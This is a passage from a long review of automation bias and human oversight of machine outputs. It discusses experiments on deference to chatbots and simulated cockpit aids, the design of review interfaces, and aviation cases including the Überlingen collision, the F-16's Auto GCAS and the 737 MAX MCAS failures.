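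Shaw and Nave use "automation bias" for particular errors of omission or commission, and "cognitive surrender" for a broader habit of depending on a machine for one's judgements. However, they measure surrender by how often people followed a wrong answer, which is very close to a commission error. A participant who checked the chatbot's working and made the same arithmetical mistake would count as having surrendered. Their measure of offloading is even stranger, because it counts people who overrode a wrong answer and got the problem right, including anyone who ignored the chatbot and solved the problem alone.

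They also argue that if people defer only because they believe the machine is accurate, feedback should weaken their deference, so deference that persists despite feedback suggests a deeper cause. But feedback combined with payment more than doubled the rate at which people overrode wrong answers, and seven problems gave them little chance to learn how unreliable the chatbot was. A cognitive miser who initially expected a chatbot to be right would behave in much the same way.

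So far, the theory explains little that automation bias and effort avoidance do not. A person given an answer by a chatbot still decides, quickly or after thought, whether to accept it, and the two familiar types of processing can describe that decision. The rise in confidence is more distinctive, since a person can follow a machine's answer without feeling any surer. The fluent explanations may have caused the rise, but Shaw and Nave did not compare them with answers given without explanations.

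Shaw and Nave's paper is a preprint, and other researchers have so far mostly adopted its vocabulary or tested related questions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating chatbots as human, accepts the distinction between surrender and offloading but notes that Shaw and Nave did not test whether human-like cues cause surrender. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, make two stronger criticisms. They argue that following a machine's advice is usually rational, so a decline in independent judgement may only reflect a sensible division of labour. They also note that Shaw and Nave's three experiments did not measure whether people would rather have given no answer.

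### Admitting ignorance, and learning when the machine is wrong

The option of not answering matters for review because a reviewer who cannot tell whether an output is right should refer it to someone else. Marcoccia and colleagues ran five experiments in which 3,132 people answered questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The chatbot was almost always wrong. Participants could always say they did not know, and in the first experiment they did so 36 per cent of the time without the chatbot and 6 per cent of the time with it.

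In the third of the five experiments, people who could consult the chatbot answered 10 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 28 per cent for people who could not, yet their confidence was higher, at 76 on a 100-point scale compared with 30. When people earned ten cents for a right answer and lost ten cents for a wrong one, those with the chatbot consulted it less and their correct answers rose to 17 per cent, but they still admitted ignorance only 2 per cent of the time. In a later experiment, where people were reminded of the payment before every question, they admitted ignorance 8 per cent of the time.

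Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation cannot explain these results, because the advice was bad. This argument is convincing only if participants could tell that the advice was bad. Someone who expects a chatbot to know about films may be wrong about the chatbot without being careless.

People seem to need feedback to correct their expectations of a chatbot's accuracy. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot and answered those five again. Depending on the condition, the chatbot argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never during the early conversations. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the chatbot that had always been right later persuaded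 them 67 per cent of the time, and the one that had always been wrong 21 per cent. Without feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 per cent, which did not differ reliably.

Reliance was high from the start and fell only when people saw evidence of errors. This supports the view that feedback accounted for much of the effect in Shaw and Nave's third experiment, and it suggests that reviewers who get no feedback may keep trusting an inaccurate machine.

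### The effort of correcting a suggestion

A reviewer who rejects an output often has to supply a replacement, which takes more work than checking alone. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of this extra work in a randomised experiment with 2,784 people recruited online. Participants checked greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. The figures were presented as the work of an AI, but the researchers had prepared them by hand. Half of the participants only had to mark a wrong figure as wrong, while the others also had to enter the right one.

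Participants who had to correct any figure they rejected made fewer rejections. They missed more errors, as a cognitive miser would, which lowered the formula's catch rate, but they also rejected fewer correct figures, which lowered its false override rate. The two effects roughly cancelled out. Accuracy was 68 per cent with the correction requirement and 66 per cent without it, and the difference disappeared once Beck and colleagues adjusted for participants' characteristics. Because it reduces rejections, the requirement would do more good with an accurate machine, where most rejections are mistakes, than with a poor one.

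A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference. It also did not matter whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong, perhaps because participants received no feedback. Attitudes to AI mattered more. Sceptical people missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct figures.

Participants caught 82 per cent of errors such as swapped digits and about 77 per cent of figures taken from the wrong cell of the table, but only 31 per cent of errors recognisable only by understanding the reporting rules. They spent about as long on wrong suggestions (54 seconds) as on right ones (55 seconds).

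Review clearly helped, at least in stopping errors. Beck and colleagues measured accuracy on seven tables, four of which carried wrong suggestions, so accepting every suggestion would have been right 43 per cent of the time, compared with the participants' 66 to 68 per cent. But it is easy to improve on a machine that is wrong more than half the time, and many participants flagged errors without replacing them. The experiment had no group working without suggestions, so it does not show whether people would have done better alone.

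### Interfaces that make people think first

If reviewers accept outputs because they do not deliberate, a designer might try to make them deliberate. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this idea in *To Trust or to Think* with 199 online workers, before chatbots were in common use. Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI recommended replacements, some of which were wrong.

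One group worked without the AI. Two groups saw its recommendation immediately with an explanation, and one of these also saw a warning when the AI was uncertain. The other three groups used what Buçinca and colleagues call cognitive forcing functions, which are meant to interrupt quick judgement:

- People had to click a button to see the recommendation.
- People made their own choice first, then saw the recommendation and could change their minds.
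- People waited 30 seconds for the recommendation to appear.

As a group, the forcing designs reduced over-reliance compared with the designs that showed an explanation immediately, but people still followed some wrong recommendations when they would have chosen better alone. The designs that reduced over-reliance most were also the least liked. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a later study of AI-assisted writing, describes the same trade-off and adds that too much disruption can overload people and make their work worse.

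Later experiments give reason to doubt milder designs, such as having people request advice or answer first. Shaw and Nave's participants had to open the chatbot themselves, but still followed about four in five of its wrong answers in the first experiment. Marcoccia and colleagues found similar results whether people requested the advice or it appeared automatically. Answering first is no guarantee either, since everyone in the experiments by Jones and colleagues had answered the questions before the chatbot argued with them. None of these studies randomly assigned people to receive advice before or after giving a first answer, so requiring one may still help somewhat.

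In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, forcing designs also helped participants with a high need for cognition the most. If an organisation adds such a step, the reviewers least inclined to check may therefore benefit least.

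## Simulated cockpits with an imperfect monitoring aid

A person who accepts a chatbot's wrong answer to a puzzle may have been unable to solve it themselves. That explanation is weaker in a cockpit, where other instruments show whether the computer is right and can often be read at a glance. Psychologists have used simulated flights, some with students and some with professional pilots, to test whether people check those instruments.

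### One hundred events and twelve failures

Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave eighty students a simplified flight display for eight trials of just over eight minutes each. The students' main job was to use a joystick to keep a symbol for their aircraft lined up with a moving target. They also had to press the correct button whenever the aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge moved into its red zone. There were 100 such events in all, and a gauge returned to normal after ten seconds if the student didn't respond.

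Half of the students had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response, but they still had to press the button themselves. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong recommendation for another six. The experimenters had told the students that the aid could fail in both ways and that the gauges and the map were always right.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
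|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events the aid handled properly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Misses among the 6 events the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong recommendations followed, out of 6 | 3.92 | Not applicable |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the unannounced events, while those without it missed 3 per cent. Students with the aid also followed 65 per cent of the wrong recommendations. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none.

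Skitka's report gives the aided students' accuracy on the unannounced events as 65 per cent, but they missed an average of 2.44 out of six, which implies 59 per cent. Aviation Today's summary of the published article, *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), gives error rates of 41 per cent for unannounced events and 65 per cent for wrong recommendations. The report therefore probably gives the error rate for wrong recommendations by mistake.

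Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999) states in its abstract that people without the aid outperformed people with it. They did so on the six unannounced events, but the students with the aid did better over all 100 events. Assuming their accuracy on each kind of event stayed the same, the aided students would have done worse overall than the unaided students only if the aid had failed on more than about 23 per cent of events.

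The students who supervised the aid scored 88.67 out of 100, slightly more than the 88 it would have scored if the experimenters had connected it directly to the buttons. They made up for 5.64 of its 12 failures, a catch rate of 47 per cent, but made errors on 4.97 of the 88 events it got right, a false override rate of nearly 6 per cent. At those rates, review reduces errors only if the aid is wrong more than about 11 per cent of the time, and this one was wrong 12 per cent of the time.

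Even this tiny benefit is uncertain. Skitka counted any response to an unannounced event, right or wrong, as noticing it, so the true catch rate may be lower. But some of the 4.97 errors were probably missed or mistaken button presses rather than decisions to overrule the aid, and a reviewer who only had to stop bad outputs might make fewer such errors.

### A second person, a prompt and a warning

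Airliners carry two pilots partly so that one can catch the other's mistakes. In her second experiment, Skitka tested whether a partner also helps to catch a machine's mistakes. She had 144 students use the same display, 48 alone and 96 in pairs. One member of each pair flew and pressed the buttons. The other shared responsibility for watching the display and had 75 multiplication problems to solve.

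The aid again left six events unannounced and gave six wrong recommendations. On average, students missed 1.85 of the unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the wrong recommendations, and pairs did no better than people working alone. If two people watched independently and each missed 31 per cent of the events, both would miss the same event only about 10 per cent of the time. Evidently the pairs did not watch independently, or the second student noticed problems and did not speak up. The multiplication may have distracted the second student. Skitka also discusses social loafing, the tendency to make less effort when others share a task. In an earlier experiment by Harkins and Szymanski, people who watched a screen for brief flashes in groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people who watched alone.

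Skitka also varied the instructions. Some students were told that they could check the aid's recommendations against the instruments, and others were told that they had to. A third group learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them, and was also told to check every recommendation. Half of the students in each group saw the word "Verify" with every recommendation.

Neither the prompt nor the bare order to check made a significant difference. Students who learned about the errors followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong recommendations, compared with 3.84 for those told only that they could check, but they missed just as many unannounced events as the others. With 96 crews, the experiment would probably have detected a large benefit from a second person or a prompt, but it could have missed a modest one.

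The training may have had an uneven effect because a recommendation reminds people of the warning. When the aid misses an event, nothing reminds them, and they have to keep scanning the gauges unprompted. A review step that begins only when a machine produces an output has the same weakness, because it doesn't prompt anyone to look for cases the machine missed.

### Professional pilots and engine fires

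Students who take part for course credit have little at stake and no training in reading instruments. In *Electronic Checklists*, Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) tested how electronic checklists affect pilots' decisions during an engine emergency on a simulated flight. According to *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026), an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three-quarters of the pilots who used that checklist followed this advice, although other cockpit indications contradicted it. A quarter of the pilots with a traditional checklist made the same mistake.

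The difference is large, but Jovchevski and colleagues and Aviation Today both give the percentages without the number of crews, and a difference this large is more likely to arise by chance if the groups are small. A quarter of the crews without the automated checklist also erred, so the emergency was confusing in itself. The comparison covers only a case in which the automated checklist was wrong, so it cannot show whether such checklists cause more errors than they prevent.

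Pilots can also act against what they believe to be right. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco on which the cockpit's alerting system falsely reported an engine fire. Before the flight, the experimenters had reminded the pilots of five other signs of a fire. Virtually all the pilots shut the engine down. In a questionnaire afterwards, they answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. They already knew the rule, so teaching it again would probably have changed little.

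The pilots' memories may have hidden the inconsistency from them. In an experiment that Mosier and her colleagues published in 1998, pilots of computerised airliners who were explaining their decisions sometimes "remembered" cues that had not been there. They would have expected to see these cues if the computer had been right. A pilot who remembers a confirming cue has no reason to think she skipped a check. An organisation that asks reviewers afterwards whether they looked at the evidence may therefore get sincere but false answers.

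The experimenters also tried to make some pilots feel more accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. However, pilots who reported feeling accountable anyway were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. Similarly, Skitka's students who felt that the aid let them hand over responsibility for the instruments missed more events and followed more wrong recommendations. Neither finding shows that feeling responsible causes people to check, since conscientious people may both feel responsible and check more. The failed manipulation suggests that assigning responsibility to a reviewer on paper will not necessarily change what she does.

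According to Jovchevski and colleagues, the 1998 experiment found experienced pilots more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones. This can still be reconciled with the idea that practice makes intuition trustworthy, because pilots who fly for years with dependable automation get used to leaving it alone and have little practice in noticing its failures.

Mosier adds in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* that automated cockpits require pilots to shift from intuition toward analysis. For example, a pilot can see that the aircraft is too high for the runway, but has to compare several displayed values to find out that the computer is following the wrong flight plan. Pilots who are expert at judging what they see through the window still need to make that comparison.

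### Did people look, and did they take it in?

A commission error in a cockpit has at least three possible explanations. The pilot may have skipped the check, read the gauge but decided to trust the computer anyway, or looked at the gauge without registering what it showed.

Skitka tried to separate the first two explanations by removing the need to check the gauges. In three questionnaire studies with 200 students in total, she described a computer and gauges that gave conflicting information. In one version, the two sources indicated a fault in different engines of an aeroplane. In the others, they gave conflicting information about overheating in a car's engine or a nuclear reactor. Each student chose between the sources 18 times, as Skitka varied how reliable each one was and how risky a mistake would be.

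Skitka scored each choice as +1 if the student followed the computer and −1 if they followed the gauges. A general preference for computers would have produced an average clearly above zero, but the three averages were 0.01, −0.01 and 0.04. In the aeroplane version, most students followed the more reliable source. She concluded that people in the flight simulations had failed to check the gauges, rather than reading and discounting them.

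That conclusion goes somewhat further than the evidence. The questionnaires stated how reliable each source was at every choice, and the students had no other task. A pilot in an emergency has to judge reliability from memory, under pressure, and could still discount a gauge. In the aeroplane version, the averages also hide two clusters of students, one leaning towards the computer and the other towards the gauges.

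In the car and reactor versions, one source indicated that the driver should stop or the operator should shut the reactor down, while the other indicated that all was well. Students tended to follow whichever source favoured action, sometimes even when it was the less reliable one. In the flight simulations, the aid usually recommended an action when the gauges showed that none, or a different one, was needed. Some of the commission errors may therefore have come from a preference for acting when in doubt that has little to do with computers.

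This preference, which Skitka calls a bias, could be sensible for the reactor. Suppose the reactor is initially as likely to be overheating as not. A computer that is right 80 per cent of the time indicates that it is overheating, and gauges that are right 90 per cent of the time indicate that it is not. If their errors are independent, there is still a 31 per cent chance that the reactor is overheating. An operator could reasonably cut off some customers' electricity to avoid a 31 per cent risk of releasing radioactivity.

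Hiding the instruments until someone asks to see them is a better way to find out whether people check. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) used a simulated life-support system for a space capsule in which an aid diagnosed faults. Participants had to click on a tank level, flow or graph to see it, and it stayed visible for ten seconds. For most faults, two to four readings were enough to check the diagnosis, so the computer's log shows who had opened the relevant readings before accepting the diagnosis.

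Manzey's group had used this method in two earlier experiments, in which 21 and 75 per cent of participants followed a wrong diagnosis from the aid. Most of them had not opened all the readings needed to check it, and they also tended not to check the aid's other diagnoses properly. This tendency was stronger among people who had never seen the aid fail during training. These findings support Skitka's view that skipped checks cause most commission errors.

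Incomplete checks don't explain all the commission errors, because a minority of participants opened every necessary reading and still followed the wrong diagnosis. Manzey and colleagues concluded from their later experiments that people make some of these errors because they actively discount the contradictory information, and others because they process it inattentively, which the researchers compare to "looking-but-not-seeing". They also found that seeing the aid fail affected people's behaviour more strongly than seeing it work well.

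It is less clear whether people check less when a machine does more of the work. In a 2001 experiment by Sarter and Schroeder, described by Manzey and colleagues, pilots dealt with ice building up on the aircraft. One aid identified where the ice was, and another also recommended what to do. Compared with having no aid, pilots did better with either one when it was right and worse when it was wrong, even though they could feel from the aircraft's movements that something did not fit. The aid that made recommendations did more harm when it was wrong. Manzey and colleagues then compared three aids, the most automated of which carried out the whole repair once the participant had confirmed the diagnosis. They expected a similar pattern but found complacency and automation bias regardless of how much the aid did.

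In a third experiment, by Lorenz and colleagues, participants spent more time checking diagnoses when the aid would act unless they vetoed it than when they had to carry out the actions themselves. They may have checked more because the veto version gave them a fixed interval in which to object.

### Attention, trust and the two types of thinking

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and proposed an explanation based on attention. People doing several tasks at once take some attention away from whatever the machine seems to be handling. Complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. They found it in experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not remove it. On this account, complacency and automation bias are closely related, since failing to check a recommendation resembles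 failing to monitor a machine.

The account fits Skitka's students fairly well, because the joystick task needed constant attention. But students with the aid tracked the target no better than those without it, and did not find the work easier. If they moved attention away from the gauges, it is unclear what they gained. Jovchevski and colleagues also cite a review by Lyell and Coiera that found automation bias among people with only one task, such as reading an electrocardiogram, so competition between tasks cannot be its only cause.

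Parasuraman and Manzey also blame excessive trust in automation, but Skitka's results do not fit this explanation well either. Her students relied on the aid too much even though they underestimated its reliability, estimating afterwards that it had announced 81 per cent of events when it had announced 94 per cent. What people say about an aid in a questionnaire may therefore be a poor guide to whether they check the gauges.

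The default-interventionist model readily explains a skipped check, because nothing about a plausible recommendation prompts the student to deliberate. A rational-effort account can explain it too, since errors had no consequences for these students. However, glancing at the gauge took very little effort, and they had been told that it was always right.

Discounting is harder to explain as a failure to deliberate. A pilot who compares the computer with the gauges and sides with the computer has used Type 2 processing but is mistaken about which source deserves more trust. More time to think would not necessarily help her. Jovchevski and colleagues regard this difference as morally important. They associate negligence with following a machine without consulting the available evidence, and deference with following it despite knowing of contrary evidence. In deferring, the operator gives up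 the human judgement she had a duty to exercise.

A pilot who looks at an instrument without registering its reading does not fit neatly into either category, because she has consulted the evidence but is not aware that it contradicts the machine. Dual-process theories partly explain this lapse, because a practised scan of the instruments can become automatic. They do not predict when a pilot scanning this way will miss an abnormal reading, which is a question about attention. Similarly, an organisation's log showing that a reviewer opened every document does not prove that she thought about any of them.

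### Military aviators, drones and cadets

*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) examined what makes people use automation by testing 17 US Army aviators with an average of nearly 2,200 flight hours. In trials of about five minutes, the aviators handled four tasks at once, including tracking a target and managing resources. They could switch on automation for any task at any time, and a prompt suggested it when their performance dropped. The automation was about 70 per cent accurate in half of the trials and 90 per cent in the other half.

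The aviators used the aid about equally at both levels of accuracy, and their stated trust in it did not predict how much they used it. They were more likely to accept a prompt when they reported a heavy workload. This is consistent with a shortage of working memory, though busy people may also have more to gain from help. With 17 participants and short trials, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of trust or accuracy. The aviators also had little time to discover which version they had.

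Leaving the automation on for an extra 10 per cent of the time was associated with a task score about one point higher. Ranes and colleagues conclude that using automation improved performance, but the aviators chose when to use it, so some of the difference may reflect who used it and when. As with Skitka's students, using automation did not make the work feel easier.

People adjust more sensibly when they can learn which kind of mistake a machine makes. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, had 68 people monitor simulated drones with a collision warning that tended either to miss dangers or to give false alarms. Participants acted on warnings more often when the system was prone to misses, and were more willing to do nothing when there was no warning if it was prone to false alarms. In both cases they relied more on the signal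 that was less often wrong. Misses and false alarms reduced trust by similar amounts when they were equally noticeable.

An engineer who lowers a warning threshold so that the system misses fewer dangers usually also causes more false alarms. Operators may then ignore some of the true warnings, so the combined performance of operator and system improves less than the engineer expected.

In real operations, military operators have both failed to catch wrong outputs and overridden right ones, the two mistakes in the error formula. Jovchevski and colleagues recount that during the 2003 Iraq War, American Patriot missile crews followed their system's mistaken classification of a British and an American aircraft, and three airmen died. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that when the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the ship's combat system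 had correctly identified it as civilian, but the crew rejected that output under extreme stress.

Kahn and colleagues tested whether future officers are prone to these mistakes. They compared 236 US Army cadets at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries on a target-identification task. Participants first identified the target themselves, then received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated, meaning they were better at judging when to follow its advice and when to reject it.

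Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and familiarity with AI may explain the difference, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. West Point selects its students, and fewer than half of the 529 cadets invited to take part completed the survey, so the cadets may have differed from the public in ways that training did not cause. They took a median of 12 minutes to complete the survey and did not have to fly an aircraft at the same time. People who judge well under those conditions may judge less well under the heavy workload that made the Army aviators more likely to accept a prompt.

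## Aircraft systems that act without waiting for the pilot

The aids in those simulated cockpits only gave advice, but some systems in real aircraft leave the pilot much less to decide. An airliner's collision-avoidance system tells the crew to climb or descend, and the rules require them to obey at once. The computer in an F-16 fighter can pull the aircraft out of a dive by itself, and software on the Boeing 737 MAX lowered the nose automatically. The F-16 system has saved pilots' lives, while the 737 MAX software contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

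### Half a minute to avoid a collision

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) works independently of air traffic control. It sends a signal to the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply with their altitude, and it calculates their distance from the delay in the reply. According to the UK CAA's *GM1 SPO.OP.205 Airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS)*, the warnings depend on the time until the two aircraft are closest, rather than the distance between them. For example, two aircraft 7 nautical miles apart and closing at 710 knots have about 35 seconds until they are closest.

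The first warning, a traffic advisory, comes 15 to 48 seconds before the closest approach and prompts the crew to look for the other aircraft. If the danger remains, a resolution advisory such as "climb" or "descend" follows, about 35 seconds before the closest approach at cruising height and nearer to it at lower altitudes. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate by data link so that one crew climbs while the other descends. According to *Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS)*, resolution advisories are designed to produce a vertical gap of 300 to 700 feet, less than controllers would normally keep.

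International standards call for a pilot to start responding to a resolution advisory from TCAS, the collision-avoidance system, within five seconds. An aircraft in level flight then needs about three more seconds to reach the required descent rate of 1,500 feet a minute. This leaves little time for a second opinion, and the designers did not intend crews to seek one. FlightGlobal quotes German accident investigators who called TCAS "a semi-automatic system" and said its design allows crews only to follow the advisory. The pilot still has to move the controls, but is not supposed to judge whether the advisory is right.

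### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev 154 was flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 69 people on board, and a Boeing 757 cargo jet was flying from Bergamo to Brussels with two. Both were at 36,000 feet over southern Germany, on courses that crossed at right angles. German investigators reconstructed the next few minutes in the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

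One controller in Zurich was handling both aircraft, working at two screens while also dealing with a third, delayed aircraft. His colleague had gone to rest, which managers had allowed for years on quiet nights. He did not know that maintenance on the radar system had stopped conflict warnings from appearing on his screen. The main telephone lines were also down, so a controller in Karlsruhe who noticed the conflict two minutes before the collision could not get through to warn him.

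Both crews received a traffic advisory 50 seconds before the collision. Seven seconds later the Zurich controller told the Tupolev to descend. Its crew had just begun to descend when TCAS issued them a resolution advisory to climb and issued the Boeing's crew one to descend. A copilot with no duties on that flight pointed out the advisory to climb. The instructor in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller repeated his instruction and told them the other aircraft was to their right, although it was to their left. Eight seconds before the collision TCAS issued a stronger advisory to climb, and the copilot spoke up again. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people on board the two planes died.

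The Tupolev's crew had noticed the machine's correct instruction but discounted it, as some participants in the simulator experiments discounted correct gauges. This time the bad advice came from a human controller, whom the crew had some reason to trust because controllers normally keep aircraft apart. Their operator's manual also gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions, although it prohibited manoeuvres against a resolution advisory. The crew had not been able to practise using TCAS in a simulator because the simulators lacked the equipment.

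BFU assumes that the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first. A default-interventionist theorist could say that the crew kept to their first decision, to descend, because they had no time to examine it. But a crew that reasoned from the manual might also have chosen to descend, so the collision does not show that more deliberation would have saved them.

The error formula treats each override as a separate mistake, but TCAS depends on both crews following their advisories. The Boeing's captain correctly followed his advisory to descend, but this no longer took him away from the Tupolev because its crew was descending too. The BFU recommended that international rules require pilots to follow a resolution advisory even when a controller instructs otherwise, unless doing so would be too dangerous.

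### How often pilots follow the advisory

Twenty years later, many pilots still do not respond as the designers intended. In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, a study for the air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) examined 12 months of radar data from flights over the busiest part of Europe. They found 1,176 initial resolution advisories that lasted at least eight seconds, and could judge the pilot's response to about 1,030 of them.

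The stricter of the two methods checks whether the aircraft had reached the required vertical speed after eight seconds. The more lenient one allows five seconds for the pilot to react and accounts for how fast an aircraft can change direction.

| Advisory | Followed after 8 seconds, strict method | Followed after 8 seconds, lenient method |
|---|---|---|
| Climb | 22% | 30% |
| Descend | 25% | 34% |
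| Level off | 43% | 63% |
| All types assessed | 38% | 55% |

The methods differ most on the share of pilots who did the opposite of what TCAS required, which was 34 per cent by the strict method and 1 per cent by the lenient one. The strict figure is probably too high, because it includes aircraft that were still climbing or descending as before even though the pilot had started to correct. By the lenient method, another 31 per cent of pilots manoeuvred in the right direction but too weakly, and 9 per cent did not respond measurably.

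Some of these pilots may only have been slow, but of the 35 who had not responded to a climb advisory after eight seconds, 20 still had not responded four seconds later and two were now going the wrong way. The advisory had ended by then for the other 13. Pilots also complied more often when they were already doing roughly what the advisory required. They followed 40 per cent of climb advisories when the aircraft was already climbing, but only two of 22 when it was flying level. Some of the apparent compliance may therefore be coincidence. For instance, a level-off advisory often comes when an aircraft is about to level off anyway.

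Michalski and Drozdowski did not investigate the reasons for the other cases, so they may not all be errors of judgement. Compliance was poor at high altitude as well as at low altitude, where pilots are often thought to ignore advisories because they can see the other aircraft. When two aircraft came close, those whose pilots followed a descend advisory passed an average of 407 feet from the other aircraft, compared with 60 feet for those whose pilots went the opposite way. The first average comes from only four cases and the second from only two.

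Pilots did better in an experiment that Pritchett and Fleming (2013) reported in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*. On average, they complied for 96.6 per cent of the time an advisory was active, though they complied fully in only 68 per cent of runs. Training helped, but changes to the traffic display made no significant difference.

### When the autopilot flies the manoeuvre

An Airbus function lets the autopilot fly the resolution advisory. According to *Autopilot/Flight Director (AP/FD) TCAS capability*, it is available on all A350s and A380s, on A330s built since April 2012, and on A320-family aircraft built since February 2017. By September 2021, about a third of the A330s and A320-family aircraft in operation were using it. If the autopilot is off, the pilot flies the manoeuvre by following guidance on the display.

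When the autopilot is engaged and linked to the collision avoidance system, the manoeuvre goes ahead unless the pilot intervenes, so the pilot's role is closer to a veto than an approval. *Link autopilot with ACAS (Airborne Collision Avoidance System)*, from the European air traffic research partnership SESAR JU, describes a trial in Toulouse in which the automatic response cut the delay to four seconds at most. A separate computer modelling study for SESAR JU found significant safety benefits at delays of up to four seconds, regardless of how many aircraft had the function or how well other pilots complied.

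These results come from trials and models, so they don't show how many collisions the function has prevented in service. In Pritchett and Fleming's experiment, an automatic response increased the number of runs with full compliance, but greatly reduced the share of time in compliance on "crossing climbs", in which one aircraft has to climb through the other's altitude.

### The F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance

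A fighter pilot who blacks out in a tight turn cannot follow an advisory, so the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control by itself. It continuously predicts the path the aircraft would follow in an emergency pull-up and compares that path with a stored terrain profile. According to Air Force Reserve Command, when the two touch, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity until it is clear of the ground.

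Waiting until that instant also limits unwanted activations, because a pilot who is flying low on purpose will usually have turned away before then. This fits the developers' priorities, which were first to do no harm, then to avoid interfering with the pilot, and only then to prevent collisions. However, waiting leaves a smaller margin if the terrain data or the aircraft's estimated position is wrong. The pilot can also override the system, according to Lockheed Martin's account on Defence Blog.

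The US Air Force began fitting Auto GCAS to its F-16s in 2013 and 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory credited it with saving 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, the latest in July 2020. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* describes a pilot from an allied country who lost consciousness during a training manoeuvre. The system rolled his aircraft upright and recovered it.

A list of saves is unusually good evidence for letting a machine act alone, because an unconscious pilot would almost certainly have crashed without the system and could not have approved its action. The list does not show how often the system acted needlessly or failed to prevent a crash.

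### The 737 MAX and its single sensor

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them further forward. The engines tended to push the nose up further when the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) was already high. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) so that the aircraft would handle like its predecessors. When a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and the angle of attack became too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down.

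In the original design, MCAS activated only when both the angle of attack and the g-force were high, and it could move the stabiliser by only 0.6 degrees. Boeing later extended it to low speeds, where the g-force would not be high, so it dropped the g-force condition. It also raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. A high reading from one angle-of-attack sensor was now enough to trigger MCAS. The aircraft had two such sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one on any flight and did not compare it with the other. MCAS could also act again five seconds after a pilot had corrected it, and keep doing so for as long as the high reading persisted.

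Boeing relied on the pilots as the remaining check. It assumed in its safety assessment that they would recognise an unwanted stabiliser movement within seconds and respond as they would to any runaway trim. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests of this assumption had left out the sensor failure, so the test pilots did not face the other alarms that a bad sensor sets off. A US House committee reported in 2020 that one Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic.

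Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, with the agreement of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The alert for when the two sensors disagreed worked only if the airline had bought an optional display, which Lion Air had not.

Indonesia's accident investigators found that in October 2018 Lion Air's mechanics fitted a second-hand sensor that a repair shop had set wrongly, so that it read about 21 degrees too high. A proper installation test should have revealed the error. On the next flight MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, until the crew, who had a third pilot with them, switched off the electric stabiliser trim and flew on to Jakarta. They reported some of the faults, but not that they had needed to switch off the trim.

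The next morning, 29 October, another crew took off in the same aircraft. MCAS activated more than 20 times. The captain kept countering it with the trim switches on his control column, then handed over to the first officer, who made shorter corrections. The aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

The FAA then ordered Boeing's instructions for such a failure to be added to the flight manual. On 10 March 2019, a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX failed just after take-off. The pilots did switch off the electric trim, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the stabiliser's hand wheel against the force of the air. They turned the power back on, MCAS activated again, and all 157 people on board died.

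Three crews faced a false MCAS activation, and one landed safely. Ignorance does not easily explain the second accident, because those pilots had instructions and began to follow them. A failure to deliberate also leaves much of both accidents unexplained, because the crews had to diagnose a system they knew little or nothing about, amid loud and contradictory warnings, while it kept moving the stabiliser. Even a reviewer who thinks clearly may have too little time, information or physical strength to correct the machine.

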